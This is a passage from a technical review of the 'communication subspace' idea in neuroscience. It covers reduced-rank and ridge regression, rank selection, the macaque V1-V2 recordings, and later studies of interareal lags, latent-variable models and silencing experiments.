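If a source neuron never changes its firing, the data don't determine its weight and the inverse in step 1 doesn't exist. The ridge solution gives it a weight of zero. Semedo encountered a milder form of this problem between stimuli, when many V1 neurons fired little. In simulated data with a single fixed map, ordinary reduced-rank fits to these quiet periods predicted stimulus-driven activity poorly, because weights that had little effect while the neurons were quiet added errors once they fired. Ridge fits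 predicted stimulus-driven activity noticeably better.

The penalty can be combined with a rank cap in two ways. Semedo, and Wu and Pillow in their main text, replace B with the ridge weights and repeat steps 2 to 4. The second method finds the exact minimum of the penalized error by using the eigenvectors of a slightly different matrix, YᵀX times the ridge weights, which Wu and Pillow derive in an appendix. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gets the same exact solution by adding artificial rows to the data, a scaled identity matrix below X and zeros below Y, and then running ordinary reduced-rank regression. The two methods agree when λ is zero but can keep different directions when the penalty is strong.

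Wu and Pillow tested the ridge version on simulated populations of 50 source and 50 target neurons joined by a map of rank 2. They set the noise so high that the source explained only about 4% of a typical target neuron's variance. With few samples, the ridge fits came much closer to the true weights than the ordinary fits did.

Wu and Pillow then returned to the V1-V2 recording and measured how well the fitted map predicted held-out data at each rank from 1 to 10. The ordinary version predicted best at rank 4. The ridge version, with λ set to 5,000, predicted better at every rank and kept improving up to rank 7. Both versions used the same data, so the three extra dimensions came entirely from the penalty. Wu and Pillow interpret them as real dimensions that noise had hidden from the ordinary fit. The better held-out predictions support this, although Wu and Pillow also selected λ by its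 performance on held-out data, which makes the ridge curve look slightly better than it would on entirely new trials.

Studies differ on this choice. Semedo used ordinary least squares for the main reduced-rank fits and ridge regression for the full-rank benchmark. The reduced-rank fits in *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* and *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* start from ridge weights. In the latter study, the rows of X are also phases of the walking cycle rather than time bins after a stimulus. Because of these differences, ranks from these papers can't be compared directly.

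### Choosing the rank

Raising the rank never worsens the prediction on the data used for fitting, so the analyst has to judge each rank on other data. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits the map on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the total squared prediction error divided by the target's total squared deviation from its mean. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* gives its range as 0 to 1, but R² on held-out data is negative when the prediction is worse than guessing the mean. Semedo's scores for individual V2 neurons ran from −0.09 to 0.52.

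As the rank goes up, held-out performance typically rises, flattens and then slowly falls once each added dimension contributes more noise than signal. Wu and Pillow's ranks of 4 and 7 are where such curves peak. Semedo instead took the smallest rank whose performance was within one standard error of the peak, measured across the ten folds. This rule gives a steadier answer, because the peak of a nearly flat curve can move between ranks from one split of the data to the next. It also favours small ranks by design.

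Suppose the held-out R² is 0.128, 0.138, 0.144, 0.146 and 0.145 at ranks 1 to 5, with a standard error of 0.010. R² peaks at rank 4, but the one-standard-error rule selects rank 2, the lowest rank with an R² of at least 0.136. With a quarter of the trials, the standard error would roughly double to 0.020. Even if the R² values stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 0.126 and the rule would select rank 1.

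The curve also gets worse with fewer trials, because the weights are less accurate and weak dimensions are affected first. Both effects probably help explain why Semedo found only about one predictive dimension with 100 trials. Semedo also found about one when the target was another set of V1 neurons, so the contrast between the two targets, on which the study rests, had largely disappeared. As Semedo added trials, both counts rose and the gap between them widened, although prediction accuracy barely changed. A recording can therefore have enough trials to measure how strongly two areas are related but too few to count the dimensions of that relation.

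### What a count of dimensions can mean

The estimated rank is the number of dimensions that detectably improve the linear prediction of these target neurons, given the number of neurons and trials, the penalty and the selection rule. It often underestimates how many linear dimensions relate the two populations, because the analysis misses weak ones first. But leaving in the average responses or pooling conditions can raise it, so it isn't a strict lower bound. It also doesn't count channels of transmission, because a common input to both areas can produce predictive dimensions too.

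Semedo tested the estimator on simulated target activity, made by passing the recorded V1 activity through maps of known rank and adding random spiking noise. The estimated ranks closely matched the true ones, especially when the true ranks were small, and they still matched closely when the simulation squared each target neuron's summed input. This is good evidence that irregular spiking and simple nonlinearities don't distort the estimated number of dimensions much. It is weaker evidence that the estimate includes every dimension, because the simulated maps came from reduced-rank fits to the real data and so lacked any dimension too weak for those fits to detect.

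For the same reasons, a rank of 2 in one study and a rank of 7 in another may describe similar connections. Semedo states that the V1-V2 results don't establish the absolute dimensionality of the interaction, and bases the argument on comparisons within the same recordings. Such comparisons require matching whatever else affects the estimated rank. *Learning differentially shapes prefrontal and hippocampal activity during classical conditioning* drew equally large source and target groups from both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, applied the one-standard-error rule to each pairing, and averaged over ten random draws. Equal numbers of neurons and trials are still not enough if one target is much noisier, because the analysis will miss that target's weak dimensions first and make its connection appear simpler.

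## The V1 and V2 recordings that gave the idea its name

*Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, published in *Neuron* in April 2019, introduced the term "communication subspace". Semedo's thesis, completed the year before, reports the same work over two chapters. The thesis and the Simons Foundation's account of the published paper both report that V2 activity relates to a small part of V1 activity, that other V1 neurons show no such restriction, and that the strongest patterns in V1 are not necessarily the ones that matter for V2.

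### The recordings

Adam Kohn's laboratory at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine recorded from three macaques under sufentanil, an opioid anaesthetic, while a paralysing drug kept their eyes still. An array of 96 electrodes sampled the layers of V1 that send output to V2. The experimenters reached V2 by lowering movable electrodes through V1 and the white matter beneath it, stopping in V2's middle layers, where most of the input from V1 arrives. They analysed only the sessions with the largest populations and the best-aligned receptive fields. These choices make direct connections between the recorded neurons more likely, but they also mean the results describe well-matched groups of V1 and V2 neurons rather than the two areas in general.

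Two of the animals contributed two sessions each, from different sites in V2, and the third contributed one. The five sessions used eight gratings each, giving 40 data sets, which Semedo analysed separately. Spike counts covered one second of each presentation, starting 160 milliseconds after the grating appeared.

In each data set, some of the V1 neurons served as a second target. For each range of firing rates, Semedo counted the neurons in V1 and in V2, then randomly drew the smaller of the two numbers from each area. The two targets therefore had the same number of neurons, between 15 and 31, and nearly the same distribution of firing rates. The remaining V1 neurons were the source for both targets. Because the draw was random, Semedo repeated it 25 times and averaged the results.

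### Similar strength, different rank

A single V1 neuron predicted about 1.1% of the variance of a neuron in the V1 target population and about 1.4% of the variance of a V2 neuron. The whole source population predicted 12.9% for V1 targets and 15.2% for V2. V1 activity therefore predicted V2 neurons at least as well as it predicted other V1 neurons nearby.

Most of the variance remained unpredicted in both cases, but this need not mean that the areas are weakly related, because irregular firing or unrecorded inputs could each keep predictions near this level. Semedo simulated target neurons whose firing rates depended only on the recorded V1 activity, but whose spikes were as irregular as a random (Poisson) process. Predictions of the real V2 activity scored 70% as high as predictions of these simulated neurons, and predictions of the real V1 activity scored 95% as high. In a second simulation,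 the target had no noise, but the analysis could use only 100 of the source neurons. Those 100 neurons explained 28% of the target's variance when the full source had 500 neurons and 10% when it had 10,000.

The two targets differed more clearly in the number of dimensions needed to predict them. In one representative data set, prediction levelled off at two dimensions for V2 and six for the V1 target. Across all data sets, the averages were 2.2 for V2 and 3.5 for the V1 target. The low-rank fits explained 15.0% of the variance in V2, nearly as much as the 15.2% explained by the full regression.

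The rank of 2.2 for V2 would mean little without the V1 target for comparison, because the estimate depends on the sample and the selection rule. Both fits used the same trials, source neurons and selection rule, and the targets matched in size and firing rate, so any bias from the procedure should affect both estimates in much the same way. Noise in V2 is also unlikely to explain the difference in rank, because the source neurons predicted V2 slightly better than they predicted the V1 target.

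The factor analysis described earlier found 5.0 shared dimensions in V2 and 3.7 in the V1 target, so V2 is not simply a less complex target. The source predicted the V1 target along 3.5 dimensions, about as many as that target had, but predicted V2 along only 2.2, fewer than half of V2's. Factor analysis and reduced-rank regression count dimensions by different rules, so the gap between 2.2 and 5.0 would be hard to interpret alone, but the near-match in V1 indicates that the two counts are roughly comparable at this sample size.

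V2 activity follows fewer dimensions of V1 activity than an equally large group of V1 neurons does, even though V2's shared fluctuations have more dimensions than that group's.

The comparison is asymmetric because the source and the V1 target are two samples of one population, recorded on the same array. A fluctuation that is widespread in V1 will appear in both samples whether or not they exchange signals, so the source should predict all of the target's shared dimensions. The V1 result therefore shows what nearly complete sharing looks like with this much data, but not what an ordinary connection between two areas looks like. V2 might be no more selective than any other area that receives input from V1, and testing that would require a third area in the same recordings.

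The evidence also comes from only three animals. Data sets from one session share the same neurons, so they are not independent, and the p-values below 10⁻⁸ that Semedo reports for the 40 data sets are too small. After averaging over gratings, which leaves five sessions to compare, the differences in predictive and shared dimensions were still significant at the 0.05 level. The permutation test flips the signs of the sessions' differences and checks how often the total is at least as large as the one observed. Five sessions allow 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which requires all five sessions to differ in the same direction. The small advantage in predicting V2 was no longer significant, but that test was two-sided, so its p-value couldn't have been below 1/16, or about 0.06.

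### Removing the predictive activity

V1 can have private signals only if it is also active outside the communication subspace. That activity could just be independent noise in single neurons, so activity that V1 neurons share but that does not predict V2 activity would be stronger evidence. Semedo looked for such shared activity by removing the V2-predictive part of the source V1 activity and testing what the remainder could still predict.

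Because V1 neurons fluctuate together, deleting the activity along one direction can leave correlated activity that still predicts V2. Suppose two source neurons have fluctuations x₁ and x₂, with a variance of 4 each and a covariance of 3, and V2 activity depends only on x₁. If we discard x₁, x₂ still predicts V2 because its correlation with x₁ is 0.75. The combination 3x₁ − 4x₂, however, has a covariance with x₁ of 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so no linear regression can use it to predict V2. With many neurons, Semedo kept every weighted sum of source activity that was uncorrelated with the predictive dimensions, and fitted a new regression from those sums to each target.

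The table gives the prediction that remained, as a share of the original.

| Source activity deleted | V2 prediction left | V1 target prediction left |
|---|---|---|
| along all V2-predictive dimensions | about 0% | 31% |
| along the same number of V1-predictive dimensions | 24% | 6% |

The zero for V2 is largely a check on the method. If the fitted dimensions contain all the source activity that predicts V2, activity uncorrelated with them cannot predict V2. A clearly positive value would have meant that the estimated rank was too low.

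The 31% is the more informative result. After the deletion, the source neurons could no longer predict V2 but could still predict other V1 neurons, so V1 neurons share fluctuations that are not reflected in the recorded V2 neurons. The reverse deletion shows that the two targets also depend on different directions. If V2 activity had depended only on the leading V1-predictive dimensions, the source could not have predicted V2 after those were deleted.

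These shares also show that the two sets of directions overlap. Deleting about two dimensions left the source with 31% of its ability to predict other V1 neurons, which corresponds to about 4% of the V1 target's total variance. Most of what the V1 groups detectably share is therefore relevant to V2 or correlated with something that is. The Simons Foundation describes groups of neurons within an area as sharing all their information with each other. That goes too far, because the number of dimensions matched within V1 but one V1 group predicted only about 13% of the other's variance.

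Semedo next tested whether V2 follows only V1's largest fluctuations. Factor analysis gave V1's dominant dimensions, and a regression then predicted V2 from the first of these, the first two, and so on. Predicting V2 equally well almost always took more dominant dimensions than predictive ones. Reduced-rank regression has an advantage here because it chooses the predictive dimensions to suit the target, while factor analysis uses only the source. But it has the same advantage when the target is in V1, and there the dominant dimensions did nearly as well as the predictive ones.

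The strongest activity patterns in V1 recordings alone would therefore be a poor guide to what reaches V2. If an intervention changed V1 activity, its effect on V2 would depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

### Other explanations for the low rank

V2 neurons differed widely in how well the source population predicted them, so the predictive dimensions might have reflected only a few neurons. For example, two well-predicted neurons with unrelated activity would give a rank of 2 even if the rest of V2 contributed nothing. Semedo therefore removed the three best-predicted V2 neurons from each data set, because the highest V2 rank in any data set was 3. The average rank stayed at 2.2. Rescaling all neurons to equal variance also gave similar results, so a few neurons with high firing rates don't explain the finding either.

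Another possible explanation is that the V2 receptive fields were farther from the source's than the V1 target's were. Although the experimenters had aligned the two areas closely, the average distance from the source was 0.58 degrees of visual angle for V2 and 0.17 degrees for the V1 target. Neurons that respond to slightly different parts of an image may share fewer fluctuations. Semedo first checked this using the sessions where V2 was about as well aligned as the V1 target, and V2 still needed fewer dimensions (2.6, compared with 4.0 for the V1 target). The second check used V1 target neurons from one corner of the array, so that their receptive fields were as far from the source's as those of V2. This required giving up the match in firing rates, but V2 also needed fewer dimensions here (2.1, compared with 3.7).

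Large misalignment did change the result. In five further sessions, where V2 receptive fields were 3.7 degrees away from those in V1, the source population in V1 predicted only 6% of V2 variance. A single dimension was enough for this prediction in 29 of the 40 data sets, and it was close to V1's dominant dimensions.

The misaligned sessions help test a third explanation, that the activity of all the neurons in both areas rises and falls together. Such global fluctuations may be more common under anaesthesia, and they would make V1 activity predict V2 activity without any selective connection. But a global fluctuation has only one dimension, and the aligned sessions typically needed two or three. The misaligned populations shared a single dimension close to the strongest pattern in V1, which is what a global fluctuation would produce. The additional dimensions, and the mismatch with V1's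 dominant patterns, appeared only when the two populations responded to the same part of the image. This suggests that they depend on either direct connections or inputs that both populations receive from that part of the visual field. One of the two or three dimensions could still reflect a global fluctuation.

A nonlinear relation between the areas could also give a misleadingly low rank. For example, if V2 responded to the square of activity along some V1 direction, increases and decreases could have the same effect, and a linear regression might miss that dimension. Semedo and colleagues developed distance covariance analysis, which finds directions in two populations whose activity is statistically dependent, whether linearly or not. After they subtracted the linear predictions from V2 activity, the method still found a dependence on V1, so the relation is partly nonlinear. The V1 directions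 involved lay within the communication subspace that the linear method had found. The thesis gives no numbers for this overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the test would have detected a weak nonlinear effect outside the subspace.

In simulations, the estimated rank did not fall when only a few V1 neurons projected to V2, so this anatomical bottleneck probably doesn't explain the low rank in the recordings.

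### Whether the gratings share a subspace

These ranks come from separate fits to each grating, so a dimension that is private for vertical stripes could predict V2 activity for horizontal ones. V1 might therefore have no dimension that is private for every grating.

Semedo first tested how well a subspace found with one grating worked for the others, by projecting the source activity for a second grating onto the first grating's subspace and fitting a new regression to predict V2 from the projection. Performance fell smoothly as the orientations moved apart, but for gratings at right angles it was still about 75% of what the second grating's own subspace achieved. In simulated data with one fixed linear map, performance stayed high for every pair, so differences in V1 activity between gratings did not cause the decline in the recordings. The subspaces overlap heavily but are not identical.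 Fitting separate straight lines to different parts of a gently curved relation would produce the same pattern.

A second analysis fitted a single map to the fluctuations from all eight gratings in a session.

| | V2 | V1 target |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive dimensions, one grating at a time | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Shared dimensions of the target, one grating at a time | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Predictive dimensions, all gratings together | 5.2 | 9.7 |
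| Shared dimensions of the target, all gratings together | 9.6 | 9.1 |

The joint rank of 5.2 for V2 is far below the total of about 18 that eight entirely different subspaces would give. Differences between gratings may not explain all of the increase from 2.2, because the joint fit had eight times as much data, which also reveals weak dimensions that the separate fits miss.

The contrast between the targets persisted. The source predicted the V1 target along as many dimensions as that target had, but predicted V2 along about half as many as V2 had (54%, compared with 44% in the separate fits).

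Repeating the removal test with the joint subspace answered the objection more directly. Removing all the activity that predicted V2 for any of the eight gratings left 18% of the original prediction of the V1 target, down from 31% with the separate subspaces. V1 neurons therefore share some activity that the recorded V2 neurons did not follow during any of the gratings, though a wider range of images might reduce this amount further.

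### What gratings leave open about natural vision

The eight gratings in this study were simple stimuli that differed only in orientation. Two separate questions about natural vision are whether fluctuations still pass through a restricted subspace when the animal sees richer images, and whether information about those images passes through the same subspace.

Semedo tested whether the result was peculiar to gratings by using recordings of 130 V1 neurons and 18 V2 units from one anaesthetized monkey, which saw a 30-second natural movie 300 times. Semedo divided the movie into segments, with lengths ranging from one second to the full movie, and subtracted the average response to each segment. Predicting V2 activity again took fewer dimensions than the number of shared dimensions in that activity, while for the V1 target the two numbers were about equal. The result therefore isn't peculiar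 to gratings, although one animal and 18 V2 units are thin evidence.

For the second question, Semedo returned to the gratings and restored the average responses that the main analysis had subtracted. The subspace found from fluctuations alone achieved 85% of the performance of a subspace fitted to the complete responses, while random subspaces with the same number of dimensions achieved 16%. But fluctuations make up much of the complete response, so the 85% could have come from predicting fluctuations again. Semedo therefore simulated spike counts in which the two areas were related only through their average responses. The fluctuation subspace then achieved 73%, compared with 25% for random subspaces. For these gratings, V1's fluctuations and its average responses relate to V2 through largely the same directions.

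This overlap is harder to assume for natural images. V1's average responses to eight gratings vary along only a few directions, and a small subspace can cover most of them. *Stimulus Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* compared V1's average responses to different kinds of stimuli and found that their dimensionality changed systematically with the stimulus.

*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) found that natural images evoked high-dimensional responses in the visual cortex of awake mice, with the variance of the nth principal component proportional to 1/n. If a response had 1,000 such components, the largest five would hold about 30% of the total variance, so a five-dimensional subspace could pass on at most that much, and less if it did not align with those components. If macaque V1 behaves similarly, either V2 receives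 only a small part of what natural images evoke in V1, or the communication subspace for natural images has many more dimensions than the fluctuations around a grating reveal. The recordings with gratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

V2 may also transform natural images in a way that gratings do not show. *The representational geometry for naturalistic textures in macaque V1 and V2* reports that responses to naturalistic textures had fewer dimensions in V2 than in V1. With gratings, V2 had more shared dimensions than V1. These results are compatible because the first describes responses to different images, while the second describes fluctuations around the response to a single image. But the argument for a communication subspace assumes that V2 activity is at least as complex as activity in the target V1 population. This would not hold for responses to textures, where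 a low-rank relationship between the areas could simply reflect the lower dimensionality of V2.

### Awake monkeys

Semedo then extended the analysis to V1 and V4, a large visual area that receives direct input from V1. Kohn's laboratory had recorded from both areas in two awake monkeys trained to judge the orientation of a grating. These recordings were much smaller than those from V1 and V2. Semedo subtracted the average response to each orientation, pooled the data across orientations, and selected 32 of 145 sessions so that V4 and the V1 target were similar in dimensionality and in how well the source predicted them. The matched sessions had on average 16 neurons in V1 and 26 in V4.

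The V1 source predicted V4 along 0.66 dimensions on average and predicted the V1 target along 1.04. An average below 1 means that in some sessions the analysis found no reliable predictive dimension. In the sessions where both targets had more than two shared dimensions, the averages were 1.04 for V4 and 1.56 for the V1 target. V4 had fewer predictive dimensions in both cases, as expected, but a single dimension doesn't reveal much structure and could be a global fluctuation.

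To see whether small samples were responsible, Semedo reduced the V1 and V2 recordings to the same numbers of neurons as the awake recordings and counted spikes in the same 200-millisecond bins. The ranks fell from 2.2 to 1.16 for V2 and from 3.5 to 1.44 for the V1 target, and the difference between them shrank to about that seen in the awake animals. Semedo concludes that anaesthesia does not explain the communication subspace. The awake data are consistent with this, but they were too limited to show a subspace of several dimensions. There is also good reason not to treat any of these ranks as a property of the brain, since the same animals and electrodes gave a V2 rank of 2.2 in one analysis and 1.16 in another.

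### Mouse visual areas and newer data sets

Mice have several visual areas close together, which makes it easier to record from many at once. In the workshop paper *Geometry of inter-areal interactions in mouse visual cortex*, Iyer, Siegle and colleagues (2022) used the Allen Institute's open recordings from awake mice viewing briefly flashed gratings. They chose 19 sessions with 5,686 neurons across six visual areas, and predicted each neuron's activity from the stimulus and the other recorded neurons. The weights from one area to another, or within an area, define a subspace of the source area's activity. The angle between two such subspaces measures how much they differ, from 0 degrees when they are aligned to 90 degrees when they are perpendicular.

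In every area, the directions related to activity within the area differed from those related to activity in other areas. The angles between these two sets of directions were larger than the angles between estimates of the same subspace from different blocks of the session, so unreliable estimation does not explain the difference. This result agrees with the removal test in macaques, where V2 and the V1 target depended on different directions in the source, and extends the finding to areas beyond V1. It does not show that areas communicate through fewer dimensions, because Iyer and colleagues compared the angles between the leading directions rather than the number of dimensions.

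The subspaces for two different target areas were generally closer to each other than either was to the subspace for activity within the source, although the difference was not significant for the leading direction in mouse V1. The targets did have distinct subspaces in these data, which fits the idea that V1 could use separate subspaces to send different signals to different areas, but much of the activity that one target follows may also reach the others.

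Iyer and colleagues also applied their analysis to PredNet, an artificial neural network trained to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet has recurrent connections within its layers and connections between them, but the angles between its internal and external subspaces did not differ significantly from the angles between its external subspaces. A layered network with recurrent connections therefore does not automatically develop the separation found in mice.

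Another difficulty is that the V1 and V2 analysis pooled a whole second of activity in one fit, and interactions between areas in mice can change faster than that. Iyer and colleagues found that the alignment between subspaces changed within tens of milliseconds of a flash. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or a neighbouring visual area in mice, and found that the set of neurons affected in the other area changed within a tenth of a second. A pooled fit would average over such changes. If the relevant directions rotate during a response, the pooled rank could be higher than the rank at any one moment.

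A larger mouse study, so far available only as a conference abstract, uses a method closer to the original. Karimi and Orlandi (2026) applied reduced-rank regression to Allen Institute recordings from 54 mice that had to detect changes in an image. They tested every pairing of six visual areas, a visual part of the thalamus, and the hippocampus. Prediction stopped improving after a few dimensions, which they interpret as evidence of low-dimensional communication subspaces. But this can also happen when a recording has too few trials or when the target population's activity is itself simple. The abstract does not compare the number of dimensions needed with the number needed to predict a matched target within the source area, or with the dimensionality of the target's own activity, so it supports a weaker claim than the macaque study does.

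Further along the macaque visual system, *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) used reduced-rank regression to predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, from activity in V4. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that interactions between areas have a lower rank than those within an area, and builds this into its model. The rank was set by cross-validation, but the study wasn't designed to test the claim, so its use of a low-rank map isn't an independent replication.

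## Correlation, direction and cause in interareal signalling

The macaque recordings show that V1 activity predicts V2 activity along only a few dimensions. The term "communication subspace" implies that V1 sends signals to V2 along those dimensions and that V2 ignores the rest. But the same correlations could also arise if a third area drove both populations, if V2 drove V1, or if a change in the state of the whole brain affected both. Wu and Pillow call the term "itself misleading" because it implies a causal measurement, while regression only finds correlations.

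### Low rank without a signal from V1

Suppose a third area sends the same fluctuation, of variance 1, to two V1 neurons and one V2 neuron. Each neuron adds its own independent noise, also of variance 1, and V1 has no connection to V2. The best linear prediction of the V2 neuron gives each V1 neuron a weight of 1/3 and explains a third of the V2 neuron's variance, about twice the share that the V1 population explained in real V2 recordings. In V1 activity, the direction (1, 1) is predictive, while (1, −1) appears private. But silencing both V1 neurons would not change the V2 neuron's activity.

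The same thing happens in larger populations. If k shared inputs are the only link between 100 V1 neurons and 30 V2 neurons, the covariance matrix between the two groups has rank at most k, and so does the fitted map. Two shared inputs would therefore give rank 2, close to the 2.2 that Semedo found. We should expect low rank from a few shared inputs, so finding it isn't evidence against them.

The rank doesn't reveal the direction of flow either. With unlimited data, the fitted map has the same rank as the covariance matrix between source and target, and swapping source and target doesn't change that rank. V2 would therefore predict V1 along as many dimensions as V1 predicts V2. If all the signals ran from V2 to V1, the regression would still divide V1 activity into predictive and private dimensions, but the private dimensions would be, roughly, those that V2 does not influence.

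The earlier argument that a brain-wide fluctuation has only one dimension works reasonably well under anaesthesia. But in an awake animal, alertness, running and facial movements could each add a dimension.

Anatomy provides some evidence against the common-input explanation. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* analyses V1-V2 recordings of the same kind and argues that projections from the upper layers of V1 make up about 95% of the inputs to V2, which would rule out a strong influence from surrounding areas. But the 95% figure counts connections, and a small minority of connections could still carry a fluctuation that many V2 neurons share. The shared input could also reach V2 through the many V1 neurons that the electrodes did not record.

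### Which area leads

Signals take time to travel, so if V1 drives V2, V1 activity should correlate most strongly with V2 activity a few milliseconds later. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, on the five V1-V2 sessions and on five V1-V4 sessions from two awake monkeys. They applied canonical correlation analysis to spike counts from a short window in each area, shifted one window relative to the other, and recorded how the strongest correlation changed with the delay.

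Shortly after a grating appeared, V1 activity led V2 activity. In an example session, the correlation between them peaked when the V2 window was 3 milliseconds later than the V1 window. Once the analysis had removed slow covariation, every session had such a peak, at an average lag of 2.2 milliseconds. V1's lead faded while the grating stayed on. After the grating disappeared, V2 led, with a broad peak at around 15 milliseconds.

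Two controls make it unlikely that these leads reflect events within each area. Pairing V1 activity from one trial with V2 activity from another abolished the leads, even though it preserved each area's response latency and firing-rate changes. The leads also didn't appear between two groups of neurons from the same area. In the sessions with misaligned receptive fields, the sharp early peak was missing but the later shift towards V2 remained. We would expect this pattern from the anatomy, because feedback connections spread more widely across the visual field than feedforward ones.

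The early peak is good evidence that V1 sends V2 some of the activity they share. The peak is sharp, its delay matches the conduction time between the areas, and it appears between directly connected layers only when their receptive fields are aligned. To produce this peak, a common input would have to reach V2 two or three milliseconds after V1 and have the same spatial precision. The evidence for direct feedback is weaker. Semedo and colleagues acknowledge that the broad peak may reflect longer routes or shared feedback from more distant areas. An area whose signals reached V2 slightly before V1 would make V2 appear to lead even if V2 did not affect V1.

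Both leads are also small compared with the correlation as a whole. The study measures them with a feedforward ratio, which takes the area under the V1-leading side of the correlation curve, subtracts the area under the V2-leading side, and divides by the sum of the two. The ratio averaged −0.040 during spontaneous activity, so 52% of the area was on the V2-leading side. Late in the grating presentation it averaged −0.005, which is almost balanced. The shift towards V2 occurred in every session, so it seems to be real, but most of the correlation is symmetric in time and could come from slow common inputs or from exchange in both directions. The correlation between simultaneous windows was lowest just after the grating appeared, when V1's lead was clearest.

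Semedo counted spikes in both areas over the same 100-millisecond bins, which are wide enough to contain signals going both ways, so some of the original 2.2 predictive dimensions could be feedback.

Semedo and colleagues also tested whether the two directions use different patterns. They took the canonical dimensions from one period and measured how much of the correlation these captured in another period, relative to that period's own dimensions. A score of 1 means that both sets of dimensions capture the same amount.

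| Dimensions found in | Tested in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| early response to the grating | middle of the response | 0.56 |
| early response to the grating | spontaneous activity | 0.36 |
| late response to the grating | middle of the response | 0.94 |
| late response to the grating | spontaneous activity | 0.45 |

The relevant patterns were therefore stable through the middle and late response but changed at both ends, even though the same neurons took part throughout. The proposed explanation is that feedforward and feedback signals use separate channels, which would let V2 influence V1 without disturbing what V1 sends forward. The analysis was designed to ignore changes in the structure of activity within each area, which removes one confound. But it compares periods rather than directions of signalling, and signals flow both ways in every period. The spontaneous period also differs from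 the others because there is no stimulus.

The awake recordings show broadly the same pattern. V1 led V4 by about 25 milliseconds early in the response, V4 led while the grating was still on, and early dimensions scored only 0.27 shortly afterwards. Anaesthesia therefore doesn't explain the reversal, but the peaks were broad and signals can travel from V1 to V4 by several routes.

Within V1, the conference abstract *Brain state and visual stimulation differentially modulate inter-layer communication subspace in V1* (2025) reports a low-dimensional relation between the input and upper layers, with a lag of about 10 milliseconds during visual stimulation and no lag without it. It attributes the lagged activity to directed communication and suggests that the unlagged activity probably comes from shared inputs. The second inference is less secure, because balanced exchange between the layers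 would also produce no net lag.

A lag between areas is harder to interpret when the average responses stay in the data. Ranjbar-Slamloo and Kamigaki (2026), in *Transient feedforward communication between somatosensory and premotor cortex supports goal-directed behavior*, recorded from the touch area S1 and the premotor area M2 while mice responded to a puff of air on their whiskers. Across 50 sessions, the correlation between the areas surged briefly after the puff, with S1 leading M2 by a short delay. Subtracting each neuron's average response made the surge much weaker, and it was no longer significant in the trials that called for a lick. Much of the surge therefore came from both areas responding to the same puff. Briefly silencing S1 made M2 neurons less selective for the stimulus, which shows that S1 influences M2 but doesn't identify the dimensions responsible.

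### Separating signals that flow at the same time

A correlation curve shows only which direction wins on balance. To separate signals that cross in opposite directions at the same moment, researchers fit models with latent variables, unrecorded quantities that the model infers from the neurons they affect. In the method called delayed latents across groups (DLAG), some latent variables belong to a single area and others appear in both areas with a delay. A shared latent z enters the two populations as

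V1(t) = C₁ z(t) + noise

V2(t) = C₂ z(t − D) + noise

where C₁ and C₂ are the activity patterns that express z in each area and D is the delay. If D is positive, V1 leads. If it is negative, V2 leads. Every shared latent has a delay of its own.

Suppose a signal u reaches V1 3 milliseconds before V2, and a signal v reaches V2 15 milliseconds before V1. A method without delays can describe simultaneous activity equally well using u and v or mixtures such as u + v and u − v, because its fit depends only on the subspace. A method with delays can distinguish the signals from their mixtures, because u and v each differ between the areas only by a time shift. The mixture u + v is u(t) + v(t − 15) in V1 and u(t − 3) + v(t) in V2, and no single shift turns one into the other.

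The model also assumes that each latent changes smoothly over time, with a correlation of roughly exp(−Δt²/2τ²) between values Δt apart, where τ is the latent's timescale. Between areas, Δt includes the delay D, so the correlation is highest when one area's activity is shifted by D. Because D can take any value, the model can estimate delays much shorter than the time bins.

In *Uncovering motifs of concurrent signaling across multiple neuronal populations*, Gokcen, Jasper and colleagues extended DLAG to three or more populations. They simulated 1,000 trials with little noise, in which two equally strong signals passed through three populations in opposite directions, with a 15-millisecond delay between successive populations. The extended model recovered both signals and estimated their delays with an average error of 0.16 milliseconds, while a method without delays returned two mixtures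 of the signals. In another simulation, with 100 trials and noise ten times stronger than the signals, the average error was 1.14 milliseconds, much less than the 20-millisecond bin width. Both simulations generated data from the model's own equations, so they test the fitting procedure but not the model's assumptions.

In the macaque V1-V2 recordings, the extended model found latents confined to each area and shared latents running in both directions. Gokcen and colleagues then applied it to V1, V2 and a third visual area, V3d. In one session, the receptive fields in V1 and V3d overlapped and those in V2 were elsewhere. V1 and V3d shared latents that V2 lacked, with V1 leading. A slower latent appeared in all three areas, first in V3d, 2 milliseconds later in V2 and another 4 milliseconds later in V1.

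Delays alone cannot distinguish between several explanations of that slower latent. V3d might pass a signal to V2, which relays it to V1, or send it to both directly over paths of different length. Or an unrecorded area might drive all three. Gokcen and colleagues list these possibilities and suggest experimental interventions to narrow them down. One of the latents shared by V1 and V3d also had the same 333-millisecond period as the drifting grating. The analysis had subtracted each neuron's mean within a trial but not its average response over time, so this latent could have come from both areas responding to the same stripes.

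Later models relax some of the assumptions. *Learning Time-Varying Multi-Region Brain Communications via Scalable Markovian Gaussian Processes* (2024) lets the delays change over time. Kong and colleagues point out that time shifts often miss changes confined to particular frequencies. Another successor represents these changes as phase delays. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* uses the multi-area model to separate latents that contribute to every recorded area from those that only some areas share. A latent that contributes to every recorded area is a natural candidate for a brain-wide state, although the model can't confirm this.

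### Comparing recordings with silencing

We can check these methods in a circuit where an intervention has established which area has more influence. Saiki-Ishikawa, Agrios and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices*, did this in mice reaching for drops of water. They silenced either the premotor or the primary motor forelimb area for 50 milliseconds with light that activates inhibitory neurons, and recorded from the other. Silencing premotor cortex changed firing in primary motor cortex more than silencing primary motor cortex changed firing in premotor cortex. In separate sessions, they recorded both areas without silencing and tested whether the firing patterns alone revealed this asymmetry.

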